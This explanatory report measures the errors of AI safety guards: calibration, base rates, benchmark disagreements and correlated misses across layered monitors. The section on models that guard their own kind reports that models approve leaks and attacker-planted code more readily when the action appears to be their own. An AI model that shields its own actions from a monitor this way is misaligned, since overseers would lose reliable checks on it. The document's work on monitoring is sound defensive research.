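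Synthetic messages also tend to be too easy. Astroware describes them as grammatical, overly explicit and unlike real traffic, while a real user may type four misspelt words. A guard can do well on such examples by recognising the generator's style. To prevent this, Astroware gives the generator real messages to imitate and applies the same style to both messages in a pair. *Fence* (2026) uses a second model that tries to tell synthetic examples from real ones, which shows the developer where the imitation fails. Both methods need some real messages, so synthetic data reduces the need for real traffic but doesn't eliminate it.

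### Test items that the guard has seen before

A guard can also do well on a test because the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Developers often train on public datasets, and many public tests come from the same sources. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while a version of Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 percentage points. A possible explanation given in the paper is that Qwen3Guard had adapted too closely to the public tests or had trained on them. The new prompts were also subtler, so overlap with the training data may explain only part of the fall.

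*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap, measured in *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that misses and false alarms both lower. The detector protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet* takes this as evidence of memorisation, which may well explain the perfect score. But a score of exactly zero suggests that the two tests also measured different things.

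Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to prevent leakage. If the question about burning down a shop is in the training set and its twin about fire investigation is in the test set, the guard has already been trained on the topic and most of the words. Astroware therefore puts everything that comes from one idea, including the twin, the reworded versions and all the translations, in the same set, either training or test.

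Astroware reports that its guard has better average results than larger open guards on seven public tests. For some of these tests, it had imitated the style of the published training portions, which is legitimate but makes its examples resemble the test items. It also reviewed the prompts that the tests labelled harmful but its guard judged harmless, and concluded that most of those labels were wrong. This is plausible because labellers often disagree, but a developer is a poor judge of its own guard's mistakes.

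### Less-used languages and dialects

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards in ten African languages. They started from questions by experts such as doctors, teachers and religious leaders in six African countries, and had language models turn these into policies and conversations. They then used Google Translate to put both into languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives some of the F1 scores:

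| Guard | All in English | Only the conversation translated | Policy and conversation translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DynaGuard | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Four of these five guards did worse outside English, and a larger model didn't help. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, did about as well in other languages as in English, but its scores were low. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard do poorly even in English, partly because they use fixed categories and can't apply the policies in the test.

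Bad translations may account for some of the gap. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst ones, which cut the Igbo test items from 388 to 98 and removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka. Guards are probably also weakest in the languages that translation software handles worst, so a test built on machine translation can't measure the worst cases.

The obvious remedy is to translate the training data too, but translating only the harmful examples can backfire. When Astroware did this, its guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Astroware now translates harmful messages together with their harmless counterparts, into 46 languages. *CREST* (2025) reduces the work by grouping 100 languages by similarity and translating its training data into only 13 of them. It relies on the guard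 to apply what it learns to the rest.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in less-used languages. But it measured the refusals that developers train into chat models, which can fail in different cases than a separate guard does.

There is less evidence on dialects, which *UbuntuGuard* doesn't test. Astroware's experience suggests that translation easily loses them, because language models tend to turn slang into formal, standard prose. Astroware tells its translator to keep the original tone, but it also requires Hindi to be in the Devanagari script, so the translated examples don't prepare the guard for the many Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters on their phones.

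### When the traffic changes

Even a good training set is built from past data. After release, users pick up new slang, the product gets new features, and conversations grow longer. Researchers call this kind of change *distribution shift*. Kramár and colleagues found that their simple linear probe struggled with a shift to long prompts, and they point to conversations with many turns as another shift that language models handle badly.

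Held-back examples can't reveal this problem if they come from the same source as the training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a research contest, had a classifier that scored an F1 of 0.834 on its own validation data but 0.448 on the contest's test. Asking a language model whether the request was harmful and searching the reply for typical refusal phrases scored higher, at 0.640, because these simpler checks depended less on the style of the training examples. The test was a contest, not live traffic, but a firm faces the same difficulty when its users change their habits, and it has no organiser to measure the drop in accuracy.

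*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a guard gives no error message when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The firm learns of the drop only when it gets correct labels, which may take days or weeks. The paper proposes watching the guard's outputs for unusual changes in the meantime. If 2% of messages normally score above 0.8 and the share rises to 5% in a week, something has changed. The cause could be a wave of scams or a popular new crime novel, so people still have to read some of the messages to find out.

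### Which messages should people review?

Reviewers usually begin with what the guard has flagged. IBM built part of its self-harm training set this way. DeLuca and colleagues trained a first detector on Reddit posts, including some from a forum about suicide, and ran it over logs with more than 156 million records. People then checked only the records it had flagged. This works well for finding false alarms, which IBM put in a separate class for the next round of training. But the man who told ChatGPT that his family would be better off after Friday used none of the usual words for suicide. If the first detector missed his message, no reviewer would see it, and the next detector wouldn't learn from it.

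Suppose a guard checks 100,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 150 of the harmful messages and misses 50, and it also flags 200 harmless ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged messages can correct all 200 false alarms but none of the misses. If the firm retrains the guard on those corrections alone, the guard will probably become more lenient. It may then miss more harmful messages, while the firm records only the drop in false alarms.

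To find the misses, reviewers have to read some of the 99,650 messages that passed. Only about 50 of these are harmful, or 1 in 2,000, so a random sample of 2,000 would turn up roughly one. Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If 1,000 such messages contain 30 of the misses, the reviewers find 30 times as many for half the work. But the other 20 got low scores, so they are the ones the guard is worst at detecting, and only random sampling will find them. When reviewers sample one group more heavily than another, they have to adjust their estimates by counting, for example, each miss found in a 1-in-100 sample as about 100 misses.

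Ideally, two people then label the reviewed messages without seeing the guard's decisions, because a reviewer who knows that the guard passed a message may be inclined to pass it too. If the policy has changed, someone must also relabel the older examples, or the guard will train on labels that follow contradictory rules. Retraining can fix one weakness but worsen another. When Niknazar and colleagues added long passages to their training set, the share of inappropriate queries their guard caught rose from 73% to 81%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 5.2% to 7.6%. A firm should therefore compare the new guard with the old one on past and recent messages before switching.

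To protect privacy, a firm can limit the random sample to users who consent, but people with something to hide or something painful to say may be less likely to consent.

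## How are a guard's errors measured, and what do they amount to at scale?

Take again the guard that checks 100,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. The usual measures of its errors all come from one table of counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Passed | 50 | 99,600 | 99,650 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

*Recall*, the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, is 150 ÷ 200 = 75%, which equals 100% minus the miss rate. *Precision*, the share of flags that are right, is 150 ÷ 350 = 43%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, is 200 ÷ 99,800, or about 0.2%. Accuracy is of little use when harm is rare. This guard gives the right verdict on 99.75% of the messages, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

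Moving the threshold changes all of these figures. The guard might behave like this on the same messages:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 180 | 2,000 | 90% | 2.0% | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 200 | 75% | 0.2% | 43% | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 0.02% | 83% | 0.63 |

The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Researchers score deepfake detectors by the area under this curve, called the AUC. The curve stays the same if harmful messages become rarer, because recall depends only on the harmful messages and the false-alarm rate only on the harmless ones. Precision falls because it depends on both kinds of message.

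The last column, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and here it is highest at the threshold that misses half of the harmful messages. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately because a false block may only waste a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a violation through.

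### A hundred harmful exchanges in ten million

Now take a chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about the share of live traffic that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged. The other numbers are invented. Each day the guard raises 90 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. In general,

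precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect recall would barely help here, because it would add only 10 true flags a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 15%. The base rate matters even more. If 0.15% of the exchanges were harmful, the same guard would be right 73% of the time.

Human reviewers could manage 5,090 flags a day, since 11 people could read them all at one minute per flag. About 1 in 57 of the exchanges they read would be harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 without the guard. But each reviewer would see only eight or nine harmful exchanges among the 480 flags they read in a day, so something like approval fatigue could set in.

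Automatic blocking stops 5,000 harmless exchanges a day, or one in 2,000. Most companies could accept that if the user only has to rephrase a question. They could not defend banning the user or calling the police on the same evidence, since 98 of every 100 people affected would have done nothing wrong.

Published tests tend to hide how many of a guard's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of an attacker controlling an agent. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One simple detector that they tested themselves had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and raised false alarms on 19% of other sessions. Half the sessions in that test were attacks,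 so about 80% of the detector's flags would be right. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be right, which is about 12 false flags for every true one.

Precision depended about as much on the kind of harmless session as on the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all chosen to look suspicious.

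A low base rate can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's flags would be right, compared with 13% of the combination's, because the combination had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high.

An operator can sometimes raise the base rate by checking fewer interactions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. A bank, for instance, could check for a cloned voice only when a caller asks to move money. Because operators rarely know the exact base rate, the paper also recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of honest users, its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an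 attack, but 8.3% when one in 1,000 is.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, Cb the cost of a wrongful block and Cm the cost of a miss. Blocking the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cb, because it does damage only if the exchange was harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × Cm. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × Cb < p × Cm, which rearranges to p > Cb ÷ (Cb + Cm).

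If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. The same guard can therefore need several thresholds, with a much lower one for showing a crisis line than for calling the police.

In the example with 10 million exchanges, blocking everything the guard flags stops 90 harmful exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones, or about 56 wrongful refusals for each harmful exchange stopped. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 56 wrongful refusals, which is easily true for help with a biological weapon but probably not for rude language.

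A guard can also send an exchange to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs Cr and the reviewer is always right. Letting the exchange through then has the lowest expected cost when p is below Cr ÷ Cm, blocking has the lowest when p is above 1 − Cr ÷ Cb, and review has the lowest in between. With costs of 1 for a review, 10 for a wrongful block and 1,000 for a miss, people would review every exchange with p between 0.1% and 90%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows this range.

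Few operators can confidently estimate the harm from a miss, and a firm may leave out harm to other people. The formula is still useful because the operator has to state how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss in order to use it.

### When a score isn't a probability

The cost rule uses p, the probability that a message is harmful, but a guard supplies only a score. The score equals p if the guard is *calibrated*, which means that 20% of the messages it scores at 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group the guard's verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A guard that is always 95% confident but right 80% of the time has an error of 15 percentage points.

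Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for nine open guards on 12 public datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4 points for judging users' messages, by a guard called WildGuard, and 11.4 for judging chatbots' answers. Most guards were overconfident, giving most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Errors also varied widely between datasets, and the original Llama Guard was off by 9 points on one set of messages and 68 on another. On messages designed to get past safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 of 0.928 but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a guard can sort messages well and still give misleading confidence scores.

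One possible cause is that the guards react to single words. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard a message that contained only a space, it rated the message 75.5% likely to be safe. When the message was the single word "unsafe", the figure fell to 18.2%.

The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides the guard's logits by a constant so that extreme scores move towards the middle. It lowered Llama Guard's average error on answers from 22.7 to 19.4 points. Another method corrects for the guard's verdict on an empty message. It lowered most guards' error on users' messages but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1, and no method worked in every case.

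Newer guards' confidence scores can also be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but have less reliable confidence than its own guard. That claim comes from a developer with a product to promote. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests separate models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On datasets these models had not trained on, even the best pairing of model and guard was off by about 20 points. Scores can also shift when a guard is used for a different task. *UniGuard* tuned a confidence threshold below which a guard passes the case to a person or a stronger model instead of deciding alone. Without special training, the threshold did not carry over well from one use to another.

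Calibration is even harder when harm is rare. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. In that set, a message that scores 0.9 has 9 to 1 odds of being harmful. If only 1 message in 100,000 is harmful in live traffic, and the messages otherwise look the same, those odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, so a message with the same score has roughly a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful. An operator who wants to block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm would have to set the threshold at about 0.999.

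Many guards can't make distinctions that fine. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to tune the threshold. When the developers capped its false-alarm rate at 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. Their guard that doesn't reason first had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5.

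Calibration alone doesn't make a guard useful, though. A program that gave every message a score of 0.00001 would be perfectly calibrated in the example above and would catch nothing. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) therefore also uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a score and the actual outcome (1 or 0). It reflects both how well calibrated the scores are and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In that study, the method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was so badly calibrated that its Brier score only matched that of a constant guess.

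### Small tests

The true miss rate of Anthropic's guard for Claude Code could lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%, because the 17% in its test came from only 9 misses in 52 cases. This range is a 95% *confidence interval*. One common method of calculating it keeps every true rate r that satisfies

|9/52 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ 52)

The square root is how much the measured rate typically varies by chance in samples of 52. If researchers drew many samples and made an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 90 misses in 520 cases, the interval would be 14% to 21%, so having ten times as many cases only shrinks it to about a third of its width.

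A guard with a perfect test score may still make errors. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, so a guard that misses none of 100 cases could still have a true miss rate near 3%.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several small guards raised no false alarms on 125 harmless queries, and concludes that they don't block legitimate technical questions. But the paper's own confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0 to 2.9%, and a rate of 2.9% would mean 290,000 false alarms a day in 10 million exchanges. Supporting a claim of a false-alarm rate of 0.05% or less would take about 6,000 harmless queries without a false alarm. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42%, based on 1 error in 238 items, so the true rate could be as high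 as about 2.3%. Anthropic's rate of 0.4% is more precise because it comes from 10,000 actions, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 attack scenarios ten times per model, but the 720 runs are not independent, because a guard that catches a scenario once will probably catch it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the true miss rate after a perfect score could still be as high as about 4% (3 ÷ 72), instead of 0.4%. If the results within each scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs would be worth about 131 independent ones.

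Abbasi and colleagues used 2,686 recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, but these came from only 117 combinations of setting and user task. They therefore correctly calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single sessions. Anthropic's figure of 6.6% for the fast check may also rest on repeated runs, since no whole number of misses in 52 gives that rate (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%).

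### Comparing guard models

*TRACE*, published in August 2026 by researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, compares 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. For each prompt, four chatbots wrote an answer and the step-by-step reasoning behind it. Three large language models then labelled everything by majority vote. The table gives some of the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

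| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 8 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |

Size explains little of this. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.2 on prompts, as good as the version 13 times its size. Most guards did worst at judging the chatbots' reasoning. The guards that explain their verdicts were also poor at quoting the words that made a text harmful, so an operator should be careful about rewriting a policy based on those explanations.

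ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, blocked far too much harmless text, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard erred mostly by missing harmful text. PolyGuard had the best balance on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 9.1%. In the example with 10 million exchanges, it would still raise about 911,000 false alarms a day while catching 90 harmful exchanges.

*TRACE* took its safe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so trick questions alone don't explain those false alarms. In many tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a guard would flag 0.1% of WildChat. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their guards look for only a few kinds of weapons, while PolyGuard covers many kinds of harm. But it does suggest that a general guard needs a much stricter setting than most benchmarks use before it can block live traffic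 on its own.

*BELLS-O* also measures cost and speed, for 33 systems from 17 developers. General chatbots had a higher median recall than dedicated guards on three of four datasets of attempts to get around safeguards, and a lower median false-alarm rate. But they were slower, and the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much. The two best dedicated detectors performed best at detecting prompt injection. *BELLS-O* repeated its content-moderation tests five times and gives intervals for the results, which few such comparisons do. Repeating the tests shows how much a system's verdicts vary on the same items, but it can't make up for having too few items.

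Another comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, covers 14 guards and 79,331 samples. It treats recall as the critical measure. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall, at 84%, ahead of Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard models three and five times as large. Recall alone is a poor basis for choosing a guard because it ignores false alarms. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reports both recall and the share of safe content that each guard lets through, but it ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which also makes guards.

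Speed depends heavily on the design. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard that classifies text without generating any. In its developers' tests, it ran up to 16 times as many checks per second as language-model guards on the same chip. Figures from different papers can't be compared directly, because the software set-up also affects speed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports 14.3 milliseconds for its guard in one set-up and 32.75 in another. Delays can be much longer when a guard has to reason about a plan. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that control robots, one guardrail made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

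### Why the order changes from one benchmark to the next

Benchmarks disagree about what counts as harmful. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores for many guards on public sets of prompts. Its developers made the table to promote their own guard, which comes first on average, but the scores of the other guards are still informative:

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | WildGuard test |
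|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |

The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model and differ only in whether "controversial" content counts as unsafe. The loose setting scores 14 points higher than the strict one on ToxicChat and 15 points lower on Aegis, probably because Aegis's labellers had a lower threshold for calling content unsafe. ShieldGemma scores almost 9 points higher than Llama Guard 4 on OpenAI's set and almost 19 points lower on WildGuard's.

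A leaderboard also covers only the guards that somebody entered. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench ranking. *TRACE* did not test them, so these two rankings can't show whether Granite Guardian is better than PolyGuard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* warns that a competitor's unexpectedly low score may come from the software adapter that connects that guard to the benchmark. Some guards' training data also overlaps with the test.

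False-alarm rates also vary with the task. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. In the study of robots, it raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and 18.4% at the planning stage.

A guard may learn quirks of its training data instead of signs of harm. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the words in AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, where it reached an AUC of 0.999. On sessions from AgentDojo it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The detector had relied partly on the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and under 5% of the attacked ones. *TRACE* may have a milder form of this problem, because it took its harmful and safe prompts from two different collections.

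Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that had not been trained on either collection. It scored a much more encouraging 0.93 on AgentDojo. But with its published decision rule and an open language model, fewer than 10% of its flags would be correct if 2% of sessions were attacks.

### From test results to live traffic

A guard's recall in a test can also overstate what it adds to a real product, because the chatbot behind it already refuses many harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested the chatbot Qwen3-32B and several guards on 647 harmful requests. In one part of the test, Llama Guard 3 caught 17 of the 77 requests that the chatbot refused but only 2 of the 91 that it answered. The gap was smaller for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 75% of the refused requests and 57% of the answered ones. Every guard did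 better on the requests that the chatbot refused. A buyer should therefore ask for recall on the harmful requests that their own chatbot answers, which general leaderboards don't report.

An operator can measure precision on live traffic fairly easily by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged exchanges. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the guard misses 10 harmful ones a day, about one in every million that it passes. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 3 million passed exchanges, which would take one person 17 years at 480 a day.

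## Can more guards or better engineering remove the errors?

A company whose guard misses 10% of harmful messages can add a second guard. If the second also misses 10%, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third such guard would reduce that to 0.1%. But guards often have trouble with the same messages. When they do, a miss by one makes a miss by another more likely, so their errors aren't independent.

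The general formula for two guards with miss rates p1 and p2 is

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent. If the guards have equal miss rates and always miss the same messages, it is 1. For two guards that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. The second guard then removes less than half of the first one's misses, instead of nine-tenths.

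Two guards can have correlated errors even if they share no defect. Suppose 80% of harmful messages are blatant and 20% are subtle, and each guard misses 2% of the blatant ones and 42% of the subtle ones, or 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both guards miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6% of harmful messages, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all harmful messages.

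Guards can also miss the same messages because they share a defect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, typed in Latin letters. If the guard on the user's message can't parse it, the guard on the answer can't either, so a company in India shouldn't estimate its joint miss rate by multiplying rates it measured in English. *SAGE* (2026) notes that layers with the same training data, base model or policy categories fail together. If one shared defect makes every guard miss the same 2% of harmful messages, the joint miss rate can't fall below 2%, however many guards with that defect the company adds.

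Adding guards also adds false alarms, because any one guard can usually block a message. Two guards that each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges would together flag up to 0.1%. In the earlier example with 10 million exchanges a day, that means up to 10,000 false alarms instead of 5,000.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)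 also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for operators, who would naturally choose the most capable models as guards.

Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

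These exam results can't give a value of ρ for guards. A guard usually has only two possible verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about an item always agree. ρ depends on whether the guards are wrong about the same items.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guards that check AI agents' actions miss the same harmful ones. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a guard should block. Four language models and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text judged each action. Two of the models, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and Claude Opus both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

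The guards could also refer an action to a person. The figures above count a referral as a catch, which is right only if someone is available to handle it. GPT-5.5, another of the four models, referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The table counts referrals as misses. The expected numbers come from multiplying the separate miss rates.

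| Guards | Harmful actions all would miss if independent | Harmful actions all missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 8.3 | 35 |
| All four language models | 0.2 | 19 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 10.6 | 14 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 8.5 | 7 |
| Rules and all four language models | 0.02 | 2 |

Together, the rules and one language model missed fewer actions than four language models did. Using models from different companies didn't help much, and a DeepSeek model overlapped with the others about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

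Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent guards:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the guards' separate miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% and jointly miss 5.5% are worth ln 0.055 ÷ ln 0.1 = 1.26 independent guards. With referrals counted as misses, any two of the four language models were worth 1.2 to 1.4, and the rules plus one model were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

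The rules probably did better in this test than they would in a new product, because their developers had already used the largest group of test cases to find gaps and add the missing rules. On 87 harmful actions from areas the rules did not cover, such as cloud security, they missed 53%. The test also had no attacker trying to get past the guards. Yang stresses that finding no correlation between the rules and the models doesn't establish that they are independent.

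Improving one guard doesn't always improve the combination either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed, because they mostly recognised actions that were easy for the models to catch.

Newer models can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Its successor, Sonnet 5, missed 95 but raised only 4 false alarms. This looks more like a change of threshold than an improvement, and an operator who upgraded without testing might not notice that the guard had become much more lenient.

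### Models that guard their own kind

The University of York's white paper on guardrails warned about using a model to guard models of the same kind. Later experiments by Goel and colleagues support the warning. Language models that marked other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

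A model can also be too lenient about something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or quality of actions and code. They presented the same items both as the model's own earlier work in the conversation and as part of a user's message in a fresh conversation. The models tended to rate an item more favourably when it appeared to be their own. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

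Just telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias, so the format of the conversation matters more than what the model is told about authorship. Giving the model more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker when a model rated work by another model or a person. A developer who tests a guard on a fixed collection of such work may therefore overestimate how well the guard will check its own.

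Running the check in a fresh conversation should avoid most of this bias with little overhead. Claude Code and Codex already use a guard that is separate from the agent. But a separate guard from the same model family may still miss the same problems the agent misses.

### A person as the second layer

A person might seem likely to make different mistakes from a language model. The experiment in which Anthropic compared 1,053 testers with its guard for Claude Code gives the counts needed to check:

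| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Guard allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 commands, and the guard missed 116. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). They both missed 110, which gives a correlation of 0.09, so by this measure their errors were nearly unrelated.

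That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the testers missed so much that the correlation would have been only 0.14 even if they had missed every command the guard missed. They stopped 15% of the commands that the guard blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands probably looked harmless to both. Adding the testers to the guard would have reduced misses only from 116 to 110, because a second layer that catches little can't add much even if its errors are independent.

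### A proof that some guards can't be perfect

Adding guards may still leave some errors, and for some policies no single guard can be free of errors either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this. The paper is a preprint (version 0.1, November 2026), but its main proof is short and builds on long-established results about what computers can and can't do.

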